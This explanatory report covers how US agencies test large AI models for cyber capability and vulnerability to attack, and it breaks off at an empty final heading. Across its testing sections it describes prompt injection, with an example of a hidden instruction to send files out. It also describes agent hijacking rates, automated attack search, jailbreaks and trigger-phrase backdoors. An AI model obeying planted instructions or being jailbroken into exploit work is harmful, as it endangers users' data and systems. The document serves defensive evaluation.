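# How the US government assesses the vulnerability risk of large AI models, and how far it may intervene

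## What vulnerability risk means, and which agencies assess it

Large AI models are programs trained on large amounts of text and computer code. Since 2023, US government agencies have tried to measure two dangers that these models pose to computer security. A model may find and exploit weaknesses in other software, or someone may attack, hijack or misuse the model itself. Both dangers are called vulnerability risk. Six bodies assess it: a small testing centre in the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Treasury and two White House offices. None of them licenses AI models, and developers mostly take government tests voluntarily. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models. How far the government may intervene in this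 way, and how far it should, is now disputed.

### A model that attacks, and a model under attack

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic used a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search widely used software for flaws. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. Security researchers call a flaw that the software's developers don't know about a zero-day vulnerability. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of them, in every major operating system and every major web browser, and nearly all without human steering.

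To break into a system, an attacker needs both a flaw and an exploit, which is a piece of code or a sequence of steps that takes advantage of the flaw. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to do the later part of this work, turning flaws into exploit primitives (small building blocks, such as a way to overwrite memory that should be out of reach) and joining these into a complete attack. A model's cyber capability therefore has several parts, and a model may be good at one and poor at another.

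The other danger is that an attacker manipulates the model itself, which requires no flaw in ordinary software. Suppose an office assistant built on a language model can read its user's mail and files, and the user asks it to summarise a document. A stranger has hidden an instruction in the document, perhaps in white type on a white page, to send the user's files to an outside address, and the assistant sends them. This can happen because a language model takes in the user's request and the document as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell instructions from material it is only meant to read. The attack is called prompt injection, or agent hijacking when the target is an agent, a model that can take actions with software tools. In a related attack, called a jailbreak, the user words a request to get past the model's safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant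 to stop it from helping with harmful requests.

Government testers treat the security of AI systems separately from their capabilities. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a notice from the Commerce Department's testing centre, lists prompt injection and jailbreaks under security, and vulnerability research and exploit development under capability evaluation.

The two can combine, since a jailbreak matters far more when the model is good at hacking. This combination apparently worried the government in June 2026. Its order to Anthropic remains unpublished, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) cites the company as saying that officials were concerned about reported ways to jailbreak the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic answered that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models.

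### Why the same skill serves attackers and defenders

A programmer must find a flaw before repairing it, and often builds an exploit to prove that the flaw is real and urgent. An attacker does the same work in secret. Much therefore depends on who finds the flaw first and how quickly users install the repair. Even after a repair is published, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to locate the flaw, then exploit it on systems that haven't been updated.

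Taking a capable model away from everybody therefore harms security as well as helping it. When Anthropic shut off its models in June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity industry, just as such models were about to change how companies find and fix flaws. Two weeks later the government let Mythos 5 return, and according to Fortune (2026), a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers got it back first.

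Technology of this sort, with both civilian and military uses, is usually called dual-use. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares advanced models with the sensors, lasers and avionics that countries control under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on dual-use exports. The comparison is useful but limited, because an exporter of lasers usually knows the buyer, while a company that offers a model to the public has a very large number of customers and can only guess their purposes from their requests.

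### How testers measure the risk

The most common instrument is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one that the company Scale AI built with the Commerce centre. It concerns chemistry, but the method applies here too. Experts assembled 600 questions with both harmless and harmful applications, and Scale tested about 30 models on them. The questions are kept private because a model trained on them could score well without having the underlying skill. Scale's research lead was surprised that models usually answered questions even when they recognised them as potentially dual-use. Testing whether a model recognises a danger is therefore a poor way to predict whether it will decline to help.

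Testing a model on separate cyber tasks also doesn't show whether it can combine them into a full attack. A real intruder has to get into one machine, look around, steal a password and move on to the next. A cyber range, which is a simulated computer network, lets testers safely check whether a model can carry an attack through all of those stages.

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and here the target is usually the model. Slides that NIST (2026) presented in March describe how staff at the Commerce centre built a replica of Google's suite of office programs, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and tested whether they could hijack agents working inside it. They also automated the attacks with an evolutionary search, which generally means trying many variants of an attack, keeping those that come closest to success, altering them and trying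 again. This measures how much effort it takes to exploit a given model. That is more informative than a pass or fail result, since a model may resist every attack on a fixed list but fail against an attacker who adapts. For the same reason, according to the slides, security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attack.

Safeguards make a model's abilities harder to assess. If a model doesn't write an exploit when asked, it may lack the ability, or its safeguards may be stopping it. To help government testers find out which, developers frequently give them versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers can use these versions to measure what the model can do, and test the finished product to see how much of that ability an outsider could use.

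The second measurement is much less useful for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because users can train the safeguards away. The developer also cannot recall copies already downloaded. Both problems are a large part of the case for pre-release testing, which means testing a model before its developer offers it to the public or to outside partners. The Commerce centre has had to examine some Chinese open-weight models after their release. For example, NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the company Z.ai released in June 2026.

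A score has consequences only once somebody sets a threshold, the level of measured capability at which the government treats a model differently. A benchmark alone cannot determine that level, because it depends on who might attack, with what resources, and against which systems. Devin Lynch, a former official in the White House cyber office, told Cybersecurity Dive that "capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them", and the same is true of thresholds.

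### The agencies and their powers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurements and writes voluntary standards. It does not regulate, so developers can legally ignore its advice. NIST houses the testing centre, which began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Most of the centre's published work carries the name CAISI.

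CAISI gets access to models through agreements with their developers. These can allow testing before and after release, let the parties exchange results confidentially, and waive the terms of service so that staff may try to jailbreak the product. In May 2026 the centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. It also chairs a taskforce called TRAINS, which brings in specialists from the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy and other agencies. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's role as leading unclassified evaluations of demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity and chemical weapons.

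The office is small for this work. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November it had no permanent leader, and the report said it had stopped publishing its research. Congress had begun asking in August why the centre's public safety reports had ceased. Publication had not stopped entirely, since NIST's website carries new guidance and an item on a Chinese model released in mid-August.

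CAISI, which tests models by invitation, cannot restrict who uses them, but another branch of the Commerce Department can. That branch administers controls on dual-use exports and can require a company to obtain a licence before sending controlled technology to foreigners. Just Security called this power the most likely legal basis for the June order to Anthropic.

The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign electronic intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Its formal role in judging AI models comes from *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed in June 2026. Under the order, the NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models have enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models". The decision is based on a classified benchmark. The order does not give the director the power to keep a covered model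 off the market.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of power, water and other essential services. It can issue Binding Operational Directives, which civilian federal agencies must obey. A directive can require an agency to fix a weakness that an AI model might exploit, but it does not bind the company that built the model.

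The Treasury, whose role is newer, leads the formation of a clearinghouse where government, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm which are real and decide which to repair first. With the NSA and CISA, it also jointly leads the design of an arrangement for early government access to models. Participation in both is voluntary for companies.

In the White House, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates cybersecurity policy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on science. Neither writes binding rules for developers, and their heads are formally only consulted about the classified benchmark, but their influence looks considerably larger. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* said National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had a leading part in the administration's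 more aggressive approach. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would answer to Cairncross and to the science office's director, Michael Kratsios. Two former officials separately told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. All of these sources are anonymous, but their accounts all point to a larger White House role. Critics fear that politics will influence CAISI's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it prominence and money.

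Trump has placed a "Super Intelligence Force" above these offices. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

### Six steps of intervention

The measures available to a government can be ranked, from least to most, by how much of the decision to release a model they transfer from the developer to the state.

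1. Guidance. The government publishes advice that developers may ignore. NIST has a draft open for comment until February 2027 on how to evaluate uplift, the extra ability that a person gains from using AI.
2. Voluntary testing. Developers let officials examine a model but may refuse, or withdraw. CAISI's agreements belong here, as does the early access in Executive Order 14409.
3. Compulsory reporting. Developers must tell the government specified facts, such as the results of their own safety tests, but officials need not test anything. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 imposed duties of this kind, and Trump rescinded it in January 2025.
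4. Compulsory testing. A model must undergo an evaluation before release, though a bad result does not in itself prevent the release. The Congressional Research Service points to a House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would mandate evaluations of certain models before deployment.
5. Preclearance. The developer may not release the model until the government approves it, as with a new medicine. Some officials spoke in the spring of 2026 of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves drugs. Tech Policy Press reads Executive Order 14409 as explicitly forbidding this. The clause is a little narrower: nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises such a requirement, which leaves Congress free to create one.
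6. An order to halt or withdraw a model. The government stops its development or takes it out of use. The June 2026 directive was formally a ban on access by foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer in order to comply, so the effect was a withdrawal. The company restored global access to Fable 5 about two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported.

A higher step can burden the industry less than a lower one. The June directive applied to one company for two weeks, while preclearance would bind every developer it covered for as long as the rule lasted. A government can also skip steps. Trump signed the order setting up voluntary testing on June 2, 2026, and Anthropic announced the shutdown of its models on June 12, with no compulsory reporting, testing or preclearance in between.

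## 2023 to 2025: reporting duties and the first government tests

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required developers of the largest AI models to report to the Commerce Department. The department also set up an institute to test models with their developers' consent. The reporting requirement lasted less than fifteen months. The institute continued after it ended, and has produced most of what the government has published about the weaknesses of particular models.

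### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to do so. One of the order's three examples was a model that enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in many kinds of target. Models that met these criteria were covered even if they had safeguards.

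Companies had to report their training plans and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. They had to state who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters) and how they guarded the weights against theft. They also had to submit the results of red-team tests and describe what they had done in response. NIST was to write guidance on such tests. Until it did, companies had to report any testing they had done on several listed dangers, including the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the development of exploits, but this interim rule did not require them to run the tests.

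The definition depended on what a model could do, which nobody can measure before the model exists. The order therefore included a temporary numerical threshold, which Commerce could replace. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences.

Owners of very large computing clusters, those with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second, also had to report. At exactly that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or just under twelve days. Real training runs more slowly, but officials could still have used a list of such clusters to see who could train a reportable model within weeks.

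The order used the same number in a part about foreign hackers. It told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce found better criteria, the order used computing power directly as a stand-in for cyber capability. A model counted as having that potential if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the size just described.

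### Estimating whether a model crosses the line

Engineers estimate the computing power used in training with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Processing one token takes roughly two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations for each parameter.

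For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is a little over a third of the threshold, so its developer would have had nothing to report under the numerical rule. For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is a fifth above the threshold.

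The formula assumes that a model uses every parameter for every token, but many newer models use only a fraction of them. If the second model used 50 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, the estimate would fall to 6 × 10^24, a twentieth of the earlier figure and far below the threshold.

### Why training compute is a poor proxy for cyber capability

The formula covers the first and usually longest phase of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further on particular skills, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026), the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and the company said this later training had led to the improvement, including better discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. Axios'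 *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The formula would give the same result for both models, because their parameters and original training tokens are the same, although GLM-5.3 is considerably better at hacking.

A developer can also give a model new abilities by training it on the output of a stronger one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. The computing power counted for the new model excludes what was used to train the stronger one. An attacker can also use more computing power when running a model, by letting it work longer or try again, and no count of training operations includes this.

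The threshold may also capture models that are mediocre at hacking, such as a very large model trained mostly for conversation or image generation. And as training methods improve, a fixed number of operations produces a more capable model each year, so the threshold gradually becomes a less useful measure of ability.

Compute has one advantage as a measure: a developer knows the figure before training starts, while a capability test can't be run until there is a model to test. The 10^26 threshold was a defensible way to decide which companies should be talking to the government, and the order also asked those companies for test results. The threshold was a much weaker basis for presuming that a particular model could or could not help a hacker.

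### The reporting rule that Commerce never finished

Commerce began with a pilot survey of developers. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent rule under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Companies would have notified the bureau every quarter if they had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions on the subjects listed in the order and given them 30 days to answer. The proposal kept the order's speed threshold for clusters but counted only those with faster internal connections than the order required. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than about 15 companies.

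The regulation would have been useful because it gave the government regular information about upcoming models, including ones that companies had not announced. But its scope would have been narrow. It would not have required government tests, set a standard that models had to meet, or given officials the power to delay a release.

Commerce had not finalized the rule when Donald Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025. He revoked Executive Order 14110 the same day, which removed the instruction on which the proposal was based. Because the rule never took effect, nobody knows how well quarterly reporting would have worked.

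### Guidance on misuse, and the first tests before release

While the bureau worked on compulsory reports, the US AI Safety Institute worked with developers on a voluntary basis. In July 2024 NIST published the institute's first draft guidance, NIST AI 800-1, on evaluating and reducing the risk of deliberate misuse of such models. NIST AI 800-1 advised developers to consider who might abuse a planned model and how, and to predict its abilities from those of comparable models before training it. It also advised them to protect the weights from theft in proportion to the danger, test the finished model, and delay release until the remaining risk was acceptable. After release, it advised them to watch for abuse and respond to it.

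A second draft followed in January 2025, with an appendix on cyber misuse. It put more weight on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. A model adds very little danger by finding a flaw that any free scanning program would find. This framing is sensible but hard to apply, because testers need to know what an attacker would have achieved without the model. The guidance was voluntary and left developers to decide how much risk was acceptable.

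OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, for testing and joint research. The institute would also give the companies feedback, working with the British AI Safety Institute. Both companies kept the right to decide when to release their models.

The two institutes first used this access on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in October 2024. Among other tests, the American team gave it 40 public "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks a program or a cipher to recover hidden text. The model solved about a third, about as many as the best earlier model. OpenAI's o1, which the institutes tested before its release in December, solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. It also solved three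 cryptography challenges that no other model had solved.

These abilities are modest by the standards of 2026, and the challenges were small, self-contained puzzles that did not involve moving through a network. The institutes described their findings as preliminary. Less reassuringly, publicly available jailbreaks got past Sonnet's built-in protections in most of the cases the American team tried. The institute's first joint test thus gave it evidence on both kinds of vulnerability risk, and the weakness of the model itself was the more striking.

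In October 2024, the Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) officially made the institute the developers' main point of contact in government for voluntary testing. It required the institute to seek access to at least two frontier models before their release, within 180 days, and to examine, among other things, whether they could assist offensive cyber operations. It separately gave the National Security Agency 120 days to build the capacity for rapid classified tests of the same danger. Today's division of labour between open testing at Commerce and secret testing at the NSA therefore predates the second Trump administration.

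### How easily could an attacker hijack an agent?

In January 2025, days before the change of president, the institute published a study of agent hijacking. Its staff used AgentDojo, an open-source test built largely at the Swiss university ETH Zurich. AgentDojo places an agent in simulated settings such as an office, a bank and a travel service. The agent receives an ordinary request from its user, but one of the emails or files it consults contains a planted instruction to do something harmful. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction.

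The agent ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using the strongest attack included in AgentDojo, the testers hijacked it in 11% of cases. American and British red-teamers then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the user requests and testing them on others. Their best attack succeeded in 81% of cases, so testing with the standard attacks alone would have made the model look fairly secure when it was not.

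The testers also added more damaging goals to the benchmark: making the agent download and run a hostile program, send out a large amount of user data, or write personalised phishing emails. The agent often complied. Success varied a great deal between goals, so an overall average can obscure a serious weakness. An attacker who can make an agent send out a company's files can do harm even if the agent refuses other malicious requests.

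Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across a set of attack goals, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the chance of all 25 failing would be practically zero (0.43^25). The rate reached only 80%, which suggests that attacks kept failing for some goals and succeeded almost at once for others. Where attackers can easily try again, the 80% figure is the relevant one for someone defending a real system.

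The study tested one model with a simulated set of tools, so its percentages do not apply to other agents. CAISI's later hijacking tests use both known attacks and attacks adapted to the model being tested.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The institute survived the revocation of Biden's order and kept much of its role when it was renamed CAISI in June 2025. Biden's memorandum had called the institute the primary point of contact for private developers, and NIST describes CAISI in almost the same words.

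The new administration's priorities are clearer from what it added and removed. In his memorandum, Biden had asked that voluntary testing also address discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression where appropriate. NIST's current list of tasks for the centre omits these subjects. It adds assessing the AI systems of foreign adversaries, looking for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and other covert behaviour in them, and opposing foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome to American companies.

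America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish the results, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The centre was to compare the capabilities of American and adversary systems, track the adoption of foreign ones, and examine whether using them brought security vulnerabilities or foreign influence. Tests of American models for national security risks continued in partnership with their developers.

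One organisation now had to measure models impartially and also promote an American lead over the country whose models it was measuring. These jobs can conflict, and its first large study under the plan reflected both.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other agencies. On software engineering and cyber tasks, where the gap was widest, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

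The models differed more in their own security. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those based on the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. In a separate test, CAISI made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. R1-0528 answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

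R1-0528 was the most secure of the DeepSeek models in both tests, so CAISI did not get these results by choosing one of the weaker ones. NIST gives both rates for jailbreaking, but its announcement gives only the ratio for hijacking. That ratio alone could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, a difference that would matter to a company choosing a model.

The study found weaknesses in three models, but it could not show that foreign models are insecure in general. A foreign model published the following year was noticeably harder to attack. Secretary Lutnick drew a broader conclusion than the tests could support, saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that the weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

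### Three evaluations of Chinese models in 2026

CAISI kept publishing evaluations of new Chinese models. In November 2025 it ranked Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model at its release. The following spring, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, had taken that position and was about eight months behind the American frontier.

The estimate of eight months comes from a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. A computer program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and CAISI then looks for the date when American models reached the same ability.

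On CAISI's published scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

This measures general ability and reveals rather little about hacking skill. Cyber tasks made up one of five equally weighted subjects, alongside software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4's cyber score of 32% was also partly an estimate, because CAISI had results for only some of the tasks and filled in the rest with the same statistical method. That method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which is least likely to hold for a model whose developer has trained it especially heavily, or very little, on one subject.

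In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) treated cyber capability separately. One of its two main cyber tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the repair for the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each of 16 stages, from reaching the faulty code and causing a crash up to running any code the attacker likes. The other test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, consists of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. CAISI reported these success rates:

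| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not given | 32% (partly estimated) |

CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall cyber capability equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In its own tests, the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), similarly found GLM-5.2 to be four to seven months behind the frontier, depending on whether the tasks were short exercises or long attacks on a simulated network. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had been six to ten months behind, so the gap was narrowing.

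GLM-5.2 also resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's models had. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, delivered through emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of them worked. CAISI's automated system for inventing new attacks eventually succeeded, after more attempts than it needed against other open-weight models but fewer than against closed American models. However, this part of the test covered only one malicious goal and one delivery method.

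The model's safeguards against misuse were inconsistent. It refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working exploit without stating a malicious purpose, so a hacker could avoid refusal by not revealing their intent.

Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint study of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, titled *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never reached the last and most serious stage, running code of its choice, which the leading American models reached in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The testers also tried it in "The Last Ones", a cyber range with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average,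 compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

However, Kimi K3 completed the whole path in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it access and told it to. An attacker can try repeatedly, and if the true chance of success were one in ten and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one complete break-in. A single success is too little evidence to establish that rate, and the test range was easier than most real networks because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built attack path. Still, the averages understate how close Kimi K3 was to being dangerous. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights four days after the study appeared.

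The next model in the series, GLM-5.3, followed quickly, and NIST lists an item on it. Z.ai launched the model on August 14 but held back the weights for about two weeks for further safety checks, giving access only to selected security partners in the meantime.

### Were the comparisons fair?

CAISI tested the abilities of the Chinese models carefully. It ran them with the settings their developers recommended and repeated some of the developers' published tests to check that it had set them up properly. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which scores were 5 to 10% lower. CAISI also published results that were unfavorable to American companies. In 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had found that one American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best model at a similar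 level of performance.

The choice of benchmarks is more open to argument. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was only about two months behind the American frontier. CAISI says it chose its tests in advance, not by their results, and two of them were private. Those are good reasons to prefer its estimate to DeepSeek's, but outsiders cannot repeat the private tests.

Small differences in procedure can also change the scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of July 8 and 24% in the joint study of July 23, a larger difference than the stated margin of error would suggest. Neither document explains it. Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes another procedure, which credits a model with a stage if it reaches that stage in any of three versions of a task. A developer's score and a government score may not be comparable unless both counted successes in the same way.

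The problem with the Kimi K3 comparison is on the American side. Shen (2026) pointed out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the American models, which averaged 76.2% against Kimi K3's 32.2%, were unnamed. The highest ExploitBench score in CAISI's report two weeks earlier had been 57.2%. The testers had also switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models to measure their maximum ability, so they compared Kimi K3 with versions the public could not use. For an ordinary criminal choosing between Kimi K3 and the public American models, the practical gap was probably smaller than 44 points.

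CAISI's security comparisons have a different limitation. In the hijacking and misuse tests of July 2026, American models ran with their full public protections, including separate filters, while Chinese models ran as bare weights on CAISI's own servers. CAISI did this because anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets it without such filters. The comparison is therefore the right one for a company planning to download a model. But it does not show that Chinese developers train their models to be less secure, and CAISI itself warns that the versions hosted by Z.ai and DeepSeek might behave differently. Testing American open-weight models under the same conditions would help separate the effect of nationality from the effect of open release.

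The tests may also have understated one risk of the Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee warned in November 2026 that the security of these models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. A backdoor, for example, might stay inactive until a particular phrase appears. CAISI's tasks include searching for backdoors, but neither the GLM-5.2 report nor the Kimi K3 study includes a test for one.

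The government plainly treats Chinese and American models unequally in what it publishes. The Action Plan directed CAISI to publish its evaluations of Chinese models, while CAISI's agreements with American developers let both sides share findings confidentially. The public reports use American models mainly as a standard that Chinese models fall short of. They therefore give a fair amount of detail about how DeepSeek agents can be hijacked, but much less about the flaws testers found in the models most Americans use.

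## 2026: Commerce's standards for testing models

In January 2026, NIST began issuing guidance on problems like the unexplained difference between CAISI's two scores for GLM-5.2. Its 2026 drafts and reports cover how to run a benchmark, how much uncertainty to attach to a score and how to keep test questions secret. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't set a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

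### Running a benchmark, from purpose to report

CAISI published the draft NIST AI 800-2 on January 30, 2026. It covers automated benchmarks, which a computer program runs and scores, and is meant mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or independently test AI systems. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the advice reflects CAISI's experience of evaluating frontier models with American developers. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses in detail the draft's nine practices, which fall into three stages.

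An evaluator first writes down what the test is for, because the purpose determines what to measure. A company choosing an office assistant may want to know how well a model usually performs. Someone assessing a severe risk may care more about the model's best attempt, which matters most for cyber capability, or its worst response, which matters most for hijacking. CAISI lists measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice.

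The evaluator then picks a benchmark that fits the purpose, a quality testers call construct validity. NIST gives an example where this is missing: people often claim that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured only how many problems it answered correctly. The evaluator also has to consider contamination, the possibility that the model saw the questions during training.

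In the second stage, the evaluator designs a protocol, which fixes settings such as the wording of the prompt and the number of attempts at each task. For an agent, the settings also include its software tools and how long it may work. CAISI gives four aims for the protocol: scores should be comparable between models, they should hold outside the test, the cost should stay under control, and each model should perform as well as it can. Comparability and best performance often conflict, because the same prompt may suit one model and handicap another, as CAISI's mathematics tests of GLM-5.2 showed.

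The evaluator then runs the test, records the results and looks for bugs. For example, a faulty grading program may reject a correct answer. The Princeton researchers found such errors in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. When they used only tasks with verified answers, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own success. Cheating can inflate scores, and the draft also covers it, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the federal government. An agent told to write an exploit might copy a published one it finds online, and an automatic grader would record a success.

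The last stage is analysis and reporting. CAISI asks evaluators to estimate the uncertainty in a score and warns that the calculation may leave out some causes of variation, such as prompt format. It suggests publishing results for individual questions as well as the average. Releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, is another emerging practice. Evaluators should also limit their claims to what they tested. For example, they can report that a model solved 40% of the tasks with specific tools and a time limit, which another tester can check, rather than call it a mediocre hacker.

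### Still a draft in December

The comment period closed on March 31, 2026, but by early December NIST's list of the centre's news showed no final version. The centre has continued to publish other documents, including NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released on November 24, which introduces the draft on uplift as SP 2400-801. NIST's new AI drafts are numbered this way, so the final version of AI 800-2 may appear under another name.

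The draft has already had some influence abroad. In November 2024, CAISI's predecessor founded an international network of government testing bodies, whose ten members include Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. In February 2026 the network agreed on a list of good practices for automated tests. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes that list as reflecting much of CAISI's work, including AI 800-2. The network's longer guide, published in July (NAAIMES, 2026), refers readers to AI 800-2 for advice on testing agents.

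Although the draft's methods are voluntary, US customers may expect developers to use them. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to help evaluate AI systems that federal agencies may buy. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) pointed out that evaluation results also increasingly influence insurance, professional credentials and regulatory compliance.

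### How much luck is in a score?

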